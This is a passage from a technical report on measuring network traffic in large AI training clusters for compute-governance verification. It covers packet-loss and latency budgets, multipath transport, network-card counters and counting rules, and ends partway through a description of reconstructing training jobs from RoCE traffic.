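The longest stalls come from timeouts. The receiver notices a missing packet only when a later one arrives, so if the last packet before a break in the traffic is lost, the sender waits until a timer runs out. NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, the settings reference for the NCCL communication library, gives the timer's length as 4.096 microseconds × 2ⁿ. With the default *n* of 20, that is 4.3 seconds. One of the training jobs in Khashab and colleagues' tests took 0.67 seconds per step, so a single timeout could delay it by more than six steps. An operator can choose a lower *n*, but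 NVIDIA notes that very large networks may need a higher one.

In a large cluster, even very rare losses add up. A cluster with 10,000 links of 400 gigabits per second, each busy a quarter of the time, would carry about 30 billion large packets per second. If one in 100 million were lost, the cluster would lose 300 packets per second. In the eight-GPU example, each card sends about 109,000 packets per AllReduce, and only the last has no packet after it. If last packets made up the same share of the cluster's traffic, one would be lost about every six minutes. If the whole job waited 4.3 seconds each time, it would lose slightly more than 1 percent of its time.

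This calculation is rough. The tolerable loss rate would be lower for smaller collectives, because a higher proportion of their packets are last packets, and higher for a card that retries before the full timeout. A large job on classic RoCE may tolerate only about one loss in 100 million packets, thousands of times fewer than the formula allows. A healthy network can stay below that rate. In each of three runs, Dong and colleagues sent 16.4 terabytes through two switches and lost four or five of about 16 billion packets, or roughly 3 in 10 billion.

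### Delay and jitter

Two recent papers seem to disagree about how much delay matters. Khashab and colleagues argue that collectives become highly sensitive to latency as links pass 800 gigabits per second. At that speed a 10-megabyte transfer takes about 100 microseconds, so an extra 20 microseconds lengthens it by about a fifth. They simulated an all-to-all collective, in which each GPU sends different data to every other GPU, on a network with 256 endpoints. Higher latency slowed it markedly at message sizes common in training.

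They also compared Spectrum-X with ordinary RoCE Ethernet on real hardware. With 64 servers exchanging data at 300 gigabits per second per connection, the 99th-percentile latency was typically 8 to 9 microseconds on Spectrum-X and about 13 on ordinary Ethernet, with up to 22 for some pairs of GPUs. A training job for the DeepSeek-V3 model on 16 servers took 667 milliseconds per step on Spectrum-X and 735 on ordinary Ethernet. When 16 more servers filled the network with unrelated traffic, the step time was 668 milliseconds on Spectrum-X but rose to 1,180 on ordinary Ethernet.

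*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* finds much less cause for concern. The researchers recorded the communication in a training run of xAI's Grok model on 4,096 GPUs with 800-gigabit links. From the recording, they worked out which operations must finish before others can start, then calculated the shortest possible running time under different network conditions. For the original conditions, the calculated time was within 10 percent of the real one.

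To study jitter, they assumed that a message normally takes 5 microseconds to cross the network but sometimes takes 250.

| Share of messages delayed | Slowdown of the Grok job |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | under 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | over 24% |

These low figures depend on how the researchers modeled rare delays. They calculated the running time once with every message at 5 microseconds and once with every message at 250 microseconds, then took a weighted average, without placing individual late messages in the schedule. With 1 percent of messages late, the result must therefore lie 1 percent of the way from the first running time to the second.

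In a real collective, rare delays can do more harm. In Prasanna's example, a collective has 64 parallel transfers, each with a 1 percent chance of being slow, so 47 percent of collectives contain at least one slow transfer. If that happened throughout the Grok job, the slowdown could be closer to the 24 percent in the table's last row than to the 1 percent in the second row. The researchers note that their model leaves out correlated congestion, and they describe its running times as lower bounds.

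The longer training steps in NVIDIA's comparison, however, reflect lost bandwidth as well as higher latency. Ordinary Ethernet switches assign each connection to one path, and several connections can end up on the same link. In a test at full load, the median pair of GPUs reached 300 gigabits per second, and some pairs reached only 25. The comparison may also favor NVIDIA, which sells the faster system and configured the slower one.

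A meter that delays every packet by the same amount causes neither collisions nor competing traffic, so the trace-driven model is the better guide to its effect. The Grok job's running time hardly changed until latency exceeded 50 microseconds. Beyond that point, about 22,500 messages lay one after another on the critical path, the chain of operations that determines when the job finishes, so each further microsecond of latency added 22.5 milliseconds to a run of about 11 seconds. Even in this range, a meter that added 1 microsecond per message would lengthen the run by about 0.2 percent. The running time of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GPUs stayed nearly flat up to about 100 microseconds of latency.

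Operators already accept latency differences of this size. Araujo and colleagues measured 5.09 microseconds between servers attached to the same group of switches and 6.54 microseconds between servers in different groups. Large transfers reached about 770 gigabits per second in both cases.

Irregular delays are more dangerous. *Reimagining RDMA Through the Lens of ML* (Warraich, Imran and colleagues, 2025) simulated 128 servers that repeatedly exchanged 25 megabytes while bursts of other traffic crossed the network. With classic RoCE, the 99th-percentile exchange took more than five times as long as the median.

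Irregular delays can also trigger rate control unnecessarily. Spectrum-X sends probes to measure the round-trip time, because a longer round trip usually means that a queue is forming. If a meter sometimes holds packets for several microseconds, the sender may respond as if the network were congested and lower its rate, and the job would then lose bandwidth as well as time.

### Spreading packets over many paths

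Newer protocols cope better with losses. One of them, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), extends RoCE and was developed jointly by OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Intel and NVIDIA. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that all of OpenAI's largest supercomputers with NVIDIA GB200 chips use MRC, as do Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers.

Classic RoCE sends all of a connection's packets along one path. An MRC card typically chooses 128 to 256 paths for each connection and switches to a different one with every packet. The packets arrive out of order, but each contains the memory address for its data, so the receiving card can write the data to memory immediately.

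*The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) describes how the protocol recovers from losses. The receiver keeps a map of the packets that have arrived and reports it to the sender, which resends only the missing ones. A congested switch can cut the data off a packet and forward just the header, so the receiver can immediately request the data again. If the sender has received no response for a while, it can send a probe to check which packets have arrived, which may avoid a long timeout.

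A sender also stops using a path after one unexplained loss, then tests the path with probes before using it again. Because MRC can replace missing packets quickly, it runs with PFC turned off.

Production results suggest that this works well for failures deep inside the network. OpenAI reports that links between switches sometimes failed and recovered several times a minute without measurably affecting training. During a job with 75,000 GPUs, operators had to reboot four switches. Araujo and colleagues report that one of them had stopped forwarding packets, which caused about a quarter of the queue pairs to lose a total of about 580,000 packets and briefly slowed the job. Rebooting the switch had no effect on the job.

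Failures next to a server did more harm. In a job with 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical module repeatedly interrupted the links of three active servers, and the entire job ran about 25 percent slower for a minute. If the optical module in a server's network card fails, all the card's links go down and its connections fail. An inline box on the server's cable would sit in this same place, where MRC has the fewest alternative paths.

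Araujo and colleagues also tested how well MRC and classic RoCE tolerate packet loss. They used 64 GPUs with 400-gigabit AMD cards, and a small program in each card randomly dropped incoming packets, as a faulty inline meter might. In a ring AllReduce with large messages, losing 0.1 percent of packets barely affected MRC but greatly slowed RoCE. At 1 percent loss, RoCE was almost unusable, and MRC reached about a third of the intended throughput.

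RoCE did better in an all-to-all exchange. With 0.1 percent loss and large messages, it hardly slowed, because each card had many connections and the others kept the link busy while one recovered. With small messages, it had no time to make up for the stalls and performed very poorly.

A meter that drops packets would still be a problem for MRC, because the cards would treat the losses as path faults and stop using good paths. If the losses occur on a server's own link, MRC cannot reliably identify which end is at fault. OpenAI's monitoring software can, and the operator might respond by taking the link out of service.

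MRC also changes what a meter on the cable would measure. Operators split each 800-gigabit card into eight ports of 100 gigabits or four of 200, and connect each port to a separate network. A meter on one cable would need to handle only 100 or 200 gigabits per second each way, but only an eighth or a quarter of each connection's packets would pass through it. The verifier would have to add up readings from every cable. A meter inside the card could instead count the packets before the card spreads them across the ports.

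Splitting the links limits the damage if one meter fails. Spectrum-X can also divide a card's traffic among four separate networks. When Khashab and colleagues cut one of the four links, the card moved its traffic to the other three in less than 3 milliseconds. In a training job for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, losing one of a server's four links slowed the training steps by less than 5 percent. With only a single link, losing it crashed the connection.

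### Training on incomplete data

Some researchers would let training continue without the missing packets. In *OPTINIC* (Warraich, Imran and colleagues, 2025), the network card never resends anything. The receiver waits for a limited time, which the software adjusts to recent conditions, and then continues with whatever has arrived. Before sending, the software mixes the numbers in each block with a Hadamard transform and spreads the results over many packets, so a lost packet causes small errors in many numbers instead of erasing a few completely.

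Warraich and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on clusters of four or eight servers. Their system reached the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast as classic RoCE on average, and up to twice as fast. Accuracy stayed stable with up to 5 percent of packets missing. However, fine-tuning small models on at most eight servers is weak evidence about training a large one from scratch on 100,000 GPUs.

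If operators adopted such a system, a meter could drop some packets without stalling a collective. But if the results depended on which packets arrived, re-running the computation, as Baker and colleagues propose, would not reproduce them unless the operator had recorded the gaps. A verifier would need a log of missing ranges, like the one Warraich and colleagues suggest keeping for debugging.

### From a slower network to a slower training step

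Only the exposed communication, the part that computation does not hide, lengthens a training step. If exposed communication takes up a share *e* of the step, and the meter makes transfers take a fraction *s* longer, the step grows by

*e* × *s*

If 20 percent of the step is exposed communication, a 2 percent slower network lengthens the step by 0.4 percent.

This holds only if the hidden transfers could take longer and still finish before the computation does. Suppose a one-second step includes 0.6 seconds of communication, and computation hides exactly 0.4 seconds of it. A 2 percent slowdown adds 12 milliseconds to the communication. The computation still hides only 0.4 seconds, so the step grows by the full 12 milliseconds, or 1.2 percent. In the worst case, when the network is busy for the whole step, a 2 percent slowdown lengthens the step by 2 percent.

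The slowdown also varies between jobs. Warraich and colleagues cite studies in which collectives take 50 to 70 percent of running time in large systems. In the trace-driven study, bandwidth made almost no difference to the Grok job, which spent most of its time computing, but the Llama job slowed sharply when bandwidth fell below 200 gigabits per second. An operator running a job like the Llama one would have more reason to insist on a strict limit.

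### A disturbance budget for a meter

The budget below, calculated for a cluster of 10,000 cards with 400-gigabit links, assumes the operator and verifier agree that metering may slow training by at most 1 percent. On classic RoCE, the budget uses about half of that 1 percent and leaves the rest for effects that the estimates omit, such as congestion.

| Disturbance from metering | Limit on classic RoCE | Limit on MRC | Estimated slowdown |
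|---|---|---|---|
| Longer transfers from lower goodput | 0.2% | 0.2% | At most 0.2% |
| Extra delay for the slowest message in each round | 1 µs | 1 µs | About 0.2% |
| Lost packets | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 25 million | About 0.1% on classic RoCE |
| Packets out of order | None within a connection | Some | None within these limits |
| Pause frames | None | Not used | None within these limits |

The goodput limit is cautious because it assumes that computation hides none of the added transfer time. The delay limit is based only on the Grok job, so other jobs may need a different one. When 10,000 cards send at once, the slowest message in a round has roughly a one-in-10,000 delay, so a meter with a low average delay could still exceed the limit. If every card has a meter, each message passes through two, so each meter can add only half a microsecond. For metering inside the card, the main question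 is how much delay the eSwitch rules add.

The loss limit for classic RoCE is one-tenth of the loss rate at which timeouts would slow training by about 1 percent. A full 400-gigabit link carries a billion large packets in 84 seconds, so a test of several minutes could expose a meter that loses too many. The limit for MRC is based on the start of the 75,000-GPU job, when losses fell well below one packet in 25 million within a couple of minutes. A meter that lost more than that would stand out from normal background losses, though its effect on training is harder to estimate.

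These limits apply to a meter that works properly and is not deliberately blocking traffic. An inline box also needs a bypass that connects its two cables directly if it loses power. Without a bypass, a single failed box could stop a job that runs classic RoCE over one cable per card.

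## Counting traffic with hardware counters

Network cards already count packets and bytes, because operators need the totals to find faults. The simplest governance meter is a program that reads these totals at regular intervals and sends them to the verifier. It needs no new device on the cable and no new rules in the card. But the total for a port combines training traffic with all other traffic on the link. Counting training traffic separately requires extra rules in the eSwitch, and some arrangements of rules slow the card down a lot.

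### Counters that already run

A card counts traffic at several points between the cable and the server. NVIDIA's *Ethtool counters* (2023) describes most of the counters that the company's Linux driver provides. The last row below covers counters that NVIDIA's developers added in 2025.

| Counter | What it includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Driver software | Packets the operating system handles | RDMA traffic |
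| Physical port | Everything on the cable | Which job or connection sent it |
| Priority | Port traffic in each of eight priority classes | Differences within a class |
| Virtual port, ordinary | Non-RDMA traffic of one virtual port | RDMA traffic |
| Virtual port, RDMA | RDMA traffic of one virtual port | Which connection sent it |
| Optional RDMA | RDMA traffic of a link, a queue pair or a group of queue pairs | Non-RDMA traffic |

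A virtual port connects the eSwitch to the server or to one of its virtual machines (software-defined computers that share the server's hardware). A verifier who read only the ordinary virtual-port counters would miss all the gradients.

Operators often give RDMA its own priority class so that pause frames affect no other traffic. The counter for that class then roughly counts RDMA traffic. But an operator could move a hidden job's traffic to another class, although the physical port counters would still include it.

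The port also counts received packets by size. On a RoCE network, a packet with 4,096 bytes of data makes a frame of 4,158 bytes, and an acknowledgment makes one of 66 bytes. NVIDIA's driver has one counter for frames of 65 to 127 bytes and another for frames of 4,096 to 8,191 bytes, so it counts data packets and acknowledgments separately without any added rule. If the operator and verifier had agreed on a minimum packet size, these counters would show whether the operator was keeping to it.

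Software on the server can read the physical port counters, but NVIDIA hides them from virtual machines, so a company that rents virtual machines in someone else's cluster could not supply the readings. The cluster's operator could, but a verifier would want the program that reads the counters to run outside the operator's control.

The newest counters are the optional ones described in *Add optional-counters binding support* (Romanovsky, 2025), which presents Linux patches for counting RDMA bytes and packets in each direction. An administrator can apply the counters to a whole link or bind them to one queue pair. Linux can also group queue pairs automatically, for instance by the process that created them, which would give a separate total for each program.

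These counters may reduce performance. Zhang (2021), in *Optional counter statistics support*, explains that NVIDIA made some counters optional because they hurt performance, but gives no figure. Those counters tracked signs of congestion, and the 2025 byte counters may have a larger or smaller effect. Both sets of patches rely on the card's packet-matching rules, so an optional counter probably affects performance about as much as a rule an engineer writes by hand.

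The operator can also reset an optional counter. Haddad notes in *RDMA/mlx5* that the byte and packet counts for one direction share a counter, which resets when a user removes both counts. A verifier should treat any fall in a running total as a reset and ask for an explanation.

### Counting by address or queue pair

The verifier can add its own rules to divide the traffic more finely. In DOCA Flow, NVIDIA's software library for programming the eSwitch, a table of rules can include a monitor that counts matching packets, meters their rate or copies them. If each card had one rule per destination server, the verifier could combine the counts to show how much traffic each server sent to every other. A cluster of 1,000 servers would need about 1,000 rules per card.

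Counting traffic by connection requires matching on the queue pair number. NVIDIA's *Matching RoCE IB BTH opcode/dest_qp* documents rules that match a RoCE packet's destination queue pair and operation code. The driver code in *net/mlx5* accepts no other fields from the header that holds them, such as the packet's sequence number. It rejects these rules on cards that use the ConnectX-5 rule format, and on other cards it rejects them in the first table. Every RoCE packet must therefore pass through at least two tables, a first one that sends it onward and a later one that holds the queue pair rules.

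Each card assigns its own queue pair numbers, so two servers may use the same one. A rule that counts outgoing traffic therefore has to match the destination address as well as the number. The numbers also change when a job starts, because the training software opens new connections. The metering program would have to learn the new numbers and install rules for them. Until it did, a catch-all rule at the end of the table could count the unlisted traffic. The counts from all the rules should then add up to the port total, after allowing for counters that include different header bytes. A growing catch-all count would reveal undeclared connections.

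The eSwitch has room for these rules, but it also uses its tables for forwarding, access control and keeping customers' traffic apart. Chang and colleagues warn that filling these tables for one program affects the others. Counters are a separate resource, and a program using NVIDIA's DOCA Flow library has to specify during setup how many it needs.

Counters can also give wrong readings when there are many of them. In the NVIDIA developer forum post *Mellanox ConnectX-6 Dx counter action limit*, a user reports creating 65,536 rules, each with its own counter, and sending traffic that matched only one rule. The counter for a second rule showed the same count. The cause could be the card, its driver or the user's program. A verifier could catch such errors by sending known amounts of traffic through selected rules before relying on their counters.

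Some cards can track far more connections. *Advancements in Traffic Processing Using Programmable Hardware Flow Offload* (2024) describes a 100-gigabit card from Napatech that can track 140 million. It can add up to 3 million new connections per second, and when its table is full, it passes the remaining packets to software on the server. An AI cluster needs much less capacity because its traffic runs over relatively few, long-lived connections.

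### Reading and exporting the counts

A meter that reports one total per day needs almost no data, but showing when traffic flowed takes frequent readings. A program on the server may not read the card at precise intervals. NVIDIA's *DOCA Telemetry Diag* describes a sampler inside the card that records a chosen set of counters at fixed intervals and stores the samples in a circular buffer. It is available on ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 with recent firmware. Software collects the samples in batches, and if it falls behind, new samples overwrite the oldest.

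In NVIDIA's example, the card takes a sample every 100 microseconds and the software collects the samples every 500 milliseconds, so each batch has 5,000 samples. NVIDIA recommends a buffer at least twice that size, or seven times that size if the software sometimes takes six times as long as usual.

At 400 gigabits per second, at most 5 megabytes pass between samples. The eight-GPU gradient exchange takes about 9 milliseconds, so it would span about 90 samples, and its start and end would be clearly visible. Readings one second apart would blend the exchange with the quiet period around it.

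Frequent sampling produces a lot of data across a cluster. The table shows the data volume if each sample contains four 64-bit counters (bytes and packets in each direction) and two 64-bit timestamps, a total of 48 bytes.

| Time between samples | One card | 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 microseconds | 41 GB per day | 415 TB per day |
| 10 milliseconds | 415 MB per day | 4.1 TB per day |
| 1 second | 4.1 MB per day | 41 GB per day |

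Even the fastest rate in the table uses only about 4 megabits per second per card, or one part in 100,000 of a 400-gigabit link. Storage is the greater burden, and a verifier could reduce it by keeping fine samples for a few random minutes and coarse totals for the rest of the time.

The sampler has a mode that starts all measurements in the same clock cycle. This makes the counters easier to compare, but the counters stop while the card collects each sample. If collection took 1 microsecond out of every 100, the totals would miss about 1 percent of a steady flow, so this mode is unsuitable for a meter that must report exact totals.

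The sampler's byte counters cover only ports, priority classes and PCIe links (the internal connections between the card and the rest of the server), so per-connection totals have to come from rules or from the optional RDMA counters. Received bytes include loopback traffic, which the card sends back to its own server, but sent bytes exclude it, so a difference between the two may be harmless.

The verifier would also need to control who can run programs that use the sampler, or at least check the timestamps for gaps. On a BlueField card in DPU mode, the program that reads the counters can run on the card's Arm cores, away from the operator's server software. But the card may allow only one program at a time to use the sampler, and another program can take control by force. In an alternative mode, several programs can share the sampler, but each can make the others' samples less frequent.

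#### When counters overflow

A counter with *b* bits returns to zero after 2ᵇ counts. On a link of *L* bits per second, a byte counter therefore wraps around after

2ᵇ × 8 / *L* seconds

The following times are calculations for a full link. The packet row assumes 4,096 bytes of data per packet.

| Counter | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, bytes | 86 milliseconds | 43 milliseconds |
| 32-bit, packets | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
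| 64-bit, bytes | 12 years | 6 years |

A program can correct for a single wrap by adding 2³² to the later reading, but it cannot determine how many wraps it has missed. If it reads a 32-bit counter every 500 milliseconds on a full 400-gigabit link, 25 gigabytes pass and the counter wraps five times between readings. The corrected difference between the readings is only 3.5 gigabytes, so the meter would miss 86 percent of the traffic during the busiest periods.

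NVIDIA's sampler can output counter values in 32 or 64 bits. At one sample every 100 microseconds, 32 bits are enough, and they nearly halve the space the values take up. But if the buffer overflows and more than 86 milliseconds of samples are lost, the verifier may be unable to reconstruct the total. With 64-bit totals, the next reading still includes everything that passed during the gap, so the verifier loses only the timing of that traffic.

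### What counting rules cost

*XenoFlow* (Schrötter, Heimbrodt and Schnor, 2025) provides the best measurement of counting rules on a BlueField-3. It describes a program that divides requests between two servers using two eSwitch rules, one for even source addresses and one for odd. Each rule counts packets and bytes, rewrites the packet's hardware address and sends the packet out of the card's other port, all without involving the Arm cores.

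The card handled at most 96.7 million packets per second and dropped any packets above that rate. For packets slightly longer than the minimum, the limit fell to 92.8 million packets per second. The results varied by less than 0.08 percent between runs.

NVIDIA's claim that the card works at line rate therefore does not hold for small packets, but large RoCE packets arrive at a much lower rate. Even with an acknowledgment for every packet, a busy 400-gigabit link carries only about 47 Mpps, half the measured limit. An 800-gigabit link could carry 94 Mpps, which would leave no margin, so an 800-gigabit card would need a faster pipeline. Packets with 256 bytes of data would exceed the limit even at 400 gigabits per second.

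The test supports these comparisons only indirectly. Schrötter and colleagues' BlueField-3 had two 100-gigabit ports, so it never carried 400 gigabits per second. They believe it has the same packet-processing cores as the 400-gigabit version, but NVIDIA publishes few details. They also tested it with ordinary internet requests, which never passed through the card's RDMA engine. The card forwarded this traffic from port to port, which is more like a separate inline box than a meter in a server's own card.

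The program added about 5.2 microseconds to a request's round trip, and this delay stayed nearly constant up to about 90 Mpps. The disturbance budget was 1 microsecond per message, so an inline box with this delay would add about five times the allowed amount. The effect on training might still be small, because even in the range where the Grok job was most sensitive to latency, an extra 5.2 microseconds would lengthen the run by about 1 percent, or 2 percent with a box at both ends of every path.

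A counting rule should add much less than 5.2 microseconds of delay if the packets already pass through the card. That figure is the difference between having the BlueField-3 in the path and leaving it out, so it includes the time to enter and leave the card and probably an extra trip through the test network's switch. Schrötter and colleagues did not compare the same path with the counters on and off, and a verifier would need that comparison.

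In their first attempt, simple forwarding reached only about 100,000 packets per second because a configuration error sent every packet to an Arm core on the card. They had to change the settings of Open vSwitch, the card's software switch, to keep the traffic in hardware. The same error on a training network would reduce a full link to less than 1 percent of its speed.

#### More rules, more tables

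Adding rules to one table can reduce a card's performance only slightly, but spreading them over a chain of tables can reduce it a lot. Katsikas, Barbette and colleagues (2021), in *What you need to know about (Smart) Network Interface Cards*, tested four older NVIDIA cards and published detailed results for the 100-gigabit ConnectX-5. They sent it 1,500-byte packets at full speed, about 8 million per second.

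| Arrangement of rules on the ConnectX-5 | Throughput |
|---|---|
| First table, more than about 85% full | Down to 0.02 Gb/s |
| One later table with 2 million rules | 100 Gb/s |
| Rules spread over 16 later tables | Down to 13 Gb/s |

The first table has room for 65,536 rules. When it was nearly full, some packets took more than 100 milliseconds to get through. The later tables did not cause such delays, so a meter should keep most of its rules there, including queue pair rules, which have to go there.

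The 16-table result would rule out a meter even with large packets. The throughput of 13 gigabits per second works out to only about 1 Mpps, and one direction of a full 400-gigabit link needs 12 Mpps. The ConnectX-5 is several generations old, but newer hardware has a similar weakness. *Accelerating Stateful Network Applications with Performance Prediction on SoC SmartNICs* (Xi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that long chains of full tables greatly reduced throughput in tests of the eSwitch of a BlueField-3, whose network hardware is of the same generation as ConnectX-7.

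Xi and colleagues also found a better way to arrange more than a million rules. One table divides the traffic by address range and sends each range to its own short chain of tables. With chains of one or two tables, 32 ranges were as fast as 16 and held twice as many rules. Matching more header fields, at least up to 16, did not affect speed. A meter could therefore match both addresses and the queue pair number in one rule without an obvious loss of speed.

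Even two tables can be slower than one. Kozlyuk (2024), in *Performance drop with HWS compared to SWS*, reports tests of a 100-gigabit ConnectX-6 Dx with 64-byte packets. The card handled 148 million packets per second when the second table delivered the packets to software. When the packets matched nothing in that table, the rate fell to 107 million under NVIDIA's newer method of managing rules. An NVIDIA engineer traced this 28 percent drop to extra rules that the driver had added to count unmatched packets.

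The rate also fell to 107 Mpps when the second table dropped every packet, and NVIDIA had not explained this by October 2024. In both cases the packets were tiny, and the reduced rate was still more than twice the 47 Mpps that RoCE traffic might need at 400 gigabits per second. It is still better for a meter if every packet matches a rule, which the catch-all rule already ensures.

Nobody can yet reliably calculate how much a new set of rules will slow packet processing. For older cards, engineers could estimate the packet rate from the number of internal lookups, or hops, that each packet needed. In *Hops meaning in DOCA Flow Tune*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, dmitry.kozliuk reported 40 to 50 hops per received packet on a BlueField-3, compared with two or three on older cards. NVIDIA replied that the newer pipeline has more internal stages and that the company has published no formula linking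 hops to speed. It recommended comparing both hops and the measured packet rate before and after a change on the same card.

#### Changing rules during training

A meter that counts each connection's traffic must add rules whenever a job opens new connections. Katsikas and colleagues found that adding 1,000 rules to the first table of the ConnectX-5 stopped all traffic for about 300 milliseconds, and adding 10,000 stopped it for about 2 seconds. In a later table, only a batch of 100,000 rules caused a noticeable interruption, of about half a second.

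These interruptions happened only when the same processor core both forwarded the packets and installed the rules. When a second core installed the rules, throughput stayed at 100 gigabits per second. The bottleneck was apparently the busy core, not the card's matching hardware. RDMA traffic should avoid this problem because it doesn't need a processor core to forward it, but these tests didn't include RDMA.

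Changing a connection's rule carries a separate risk that some of its packets go uncounted. The cards that Katsikas and colleagues tested could not modify a rule in one step, so software had to delete the old rule and then add a new one, and packets could arrive in between. To avoid this, the metering program could install all its rules before training starts and leave them unchanged until the job ends. If a connection opened later, the program could add a rule for it without changing the others.

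### When one connection uses several ports

Counting by connection is harder under MRC because the meter has to add up readings from every port the connection uses. With eight ports of 100 gigabits per second, multiplying one port's count by eight could give the wrong total, because the card may use some ports more than others.

Those readings also need accurate timestamps. If the meter takes 1 millisecond to read all eight ports while they are busy, the last port may have carried another 12.5 megabytes by the time it is read. The total for all eight could be wrong by up to 88 megabytes. This would badly distort a graph of a 9-millisecond gradient exchange, but it hardly matters for a daily total, because the error does not build up across readings.

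Packet loss can make the sender's and receiver's counts differ. If a packet is lost on one path and the sender resends it on another, the sender's ports count it twice and the receiver's ports count it once. When a congested switch trims a packet to its header, the receiver's card counts the packet but almost none of its bytes. On such a network, a gap between the two totals does not prove cheating unless it is larger than these losses can explain.

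The card's PCIe counters partly solve this because they measure data before the card divides it among the ports. However, they give one total for the whole card rather than one per connection, and they include some commands and status messages that never reach the network. The best way to get per-connection totals would be a rule that acts before the packets separate. NVIDIA documents queue pair matching for standard RoCE packets, so an engineer would first have to check that the same rules recognize MRC packets.

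### What byte counts reveal about computation

Byte counts are most useful for testing a specific claim, such as the declared run of 10,000 steps on eight GPUs. Headers and checksums raise each port's count from 4.48 terabytes of gradients to about 4.55. Acknowledgments for the data the port receives could add as much as 0.07 terabytes, depending on how many packets each one covers. If nothing else uses the link, the verifier should expect 4.55 to 4.62 terabytes per port.

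The range is 72 gigabytes wide, which leaves a little room for hidden work, about 160 extra steps of the same model. The verifier can narrow the range with the packet-size counters on the receiving cards, which separate acknowledgments from data. Storage traffic on the same link would add more uncertainty, so the operator would have to declare it too or send it through another card.

A matching total does not prove that the declared run took place, because another job, padded if necessary, could send the same number of bytes. The count also reveals little about how much the GPUs computed. A common estimate puts the computation for training at

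6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. The formula for the gradient exchange contains the size of the model and the number of GPUs, but not the number of tokens. If each GPU in the example processes 8,000 tokens per step, it performs about 6 trillion operations. With 80,000 tokens per step, it performs about 61 trillion. It sends 448 megabytes either way.

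An operator can also reduce the traffic in other ways. Storing each gradient value in one byte instead of two would halve it, and exchanging gradients every 100 steps instead of every step would cut it by 99 percent, though either change might harm the model's accuracy. Traffic within an NVLink group never reaches the network card. A limit on bytes therefore limits computation only if the verifier can also check how the operator is training, for instance by re-running samples of the work, as Baker and colleagues propose.

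Low counts between groups of servers are stronger evidence. Suppose an operator claims that two halves of a cluster run separate jobs, and every card counts its traffic by destination address. If the counts between the halves stay at zero, they exchanged nothing directly over those cards. They could still communicate through a third server, such as a shared storage system, so the verifier would need to count that server's traffic too. Sending dummy data between the halves would not help the operator, because it would raise counts that should be zero.

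The verifier can also compare counters between servers, since the bytes one server sends to another should match the bytes the other receives, apart from losses. To hide a transfer, an operator would then have to falsify the counts at both ends, and perhaps those of the switches in between. NVIDIA specifies that received bytes include each frame's 4-byte checksum but does not say whether sent bytes do. If they don't, this alone could make the two counts differ by 0.1 percent with large packets, so the verifier should first measure the normal difference with known traffic.

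## Classifying traffic by header or in software

A byte count is more useful to a verifier who also knows what kind of traffic the bytes belong to. Network cards can already sort packets in hardware by a few header fields. It is harder to tell from traffic patterns whether a cluster is training a model or serving one (using it to answer requests), and there is little evidence on whether this can be done with RDMA traffic.

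### What RoCE headers contain

Every RoCE packet begins with Ethernet, IP and UDP headers. Zhou explains in *ethdev* that UDP port 4791 marks the packet as RoCE. RDMA's base transport header follows the UDP header. Some packets then have extension headers, and the data and a checksum come last.

| Field | What it reveals | Can an eSwitch rule match it? |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | Sending and receiving servers | Yes |
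| UDP destination port | Whether the packet is RoCE | Yes |
| Operation code | Type of packet, such as a write or an acknowledgment | Yes |
| Destination queue pair | Which connection the packet belongs to | Yes |
| Sequence number | Position in the connection's stream of packets | No |
| Length | Size of the packet or the whole message | Not in the RoCE rules, but counters total the bytes |

The NVIDIA rules for counting by connection use only two RDMA fields, the operation code and the queue pair, and the example code in DPDK's 26.03 release still matches both. The overview in NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* does not list RDMA's transport header among the protocols that DOCA Flow rules can match. NVIDIA's own programming library may therefore not support matching these fields, and an engineer might have to write the rules with DPDK.

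Operation codes can be used to count messages as well as to separate data from acknowledgments. When an RDMA write fills several packets, the first, middle and last packets have different codes, and a write that fits into one packet has its own code. Rules that match the "first" and "only" codes therefore count messages, and dividing the total bytes by that count gives the average message size. If NCCL sent the eight-GPU gradient exchange in 1-megabyte messages, each card would send 448 "first" packets among about 109,000 packets.

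Another code marks the congestion notifications that tell a sender to slow down. Zhou lists monitoring these notifications as one use for the rules. An operator could count them before and after turning on a meter to see whether it was causing congestion.

Header rules work best for checking what an operator has declared. If an operator declares that 64 servers form one job and exchange gradients in large writes, a few hundred rules per card can show whether the traffic fits that description. Header rules are much weaker at identifying undeclared work, because the operator decides which servers communicate, how large the messages are and whether the software uses writes or reads. Encryption below the RDMA layer would also hide the operation code and queue pair, so the rules could not match on them.

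### Inferring training or serving from traffic

Several governance proposals go further and would classify the workload itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the number of chips, their steady high load and their communication patterns could identify the largest training runs. It mentions network switches as one place to measure these.

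Message size seems an obvious way to tell training traffic from serving traffic. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes training as producing many medium to large flows at once, while serving mostly needs small to medium messages that arrive quickly. In one common serving operation, GPUs exchange data between the specialized parts of a model, moving only a few megabytes at a time.

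But serving now produces very large transfers too. In many newer systems, one group of GPUs processes the user's prompt and another generates the answer. The first group has to send the second its KV cache, the intermediate results stored for every token of the prompt. *ARK* (2026) describes transfers that last several seconds, and names Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek-V3 as models served this way. A rule that treated every large flow as training would flag these systems by mistake.

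The timing and direction of traffic may be better clues to whether it comes from training or serving. Gradient exchanges recur at every training step, and in a ring AllReduce each card sends as much as it receives. KV caches travel in one direction, whenever users send prompts. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and serving may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

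#### The closest experiment on RoCE traffic

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, reconstructed training jobs from RoCE traffic alone. They built their system for a cloud provider that rents out GPUs and cannot see how its customers have set up their jobs. The provider's switches copy parts of the packets to a monitoring server, which records the start time, duration, size, source and destination of each flow. The system then works in four steps:

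1. It groups GPUs that exchange data. Traffic inside a server never reaches the switches, so it also merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers.
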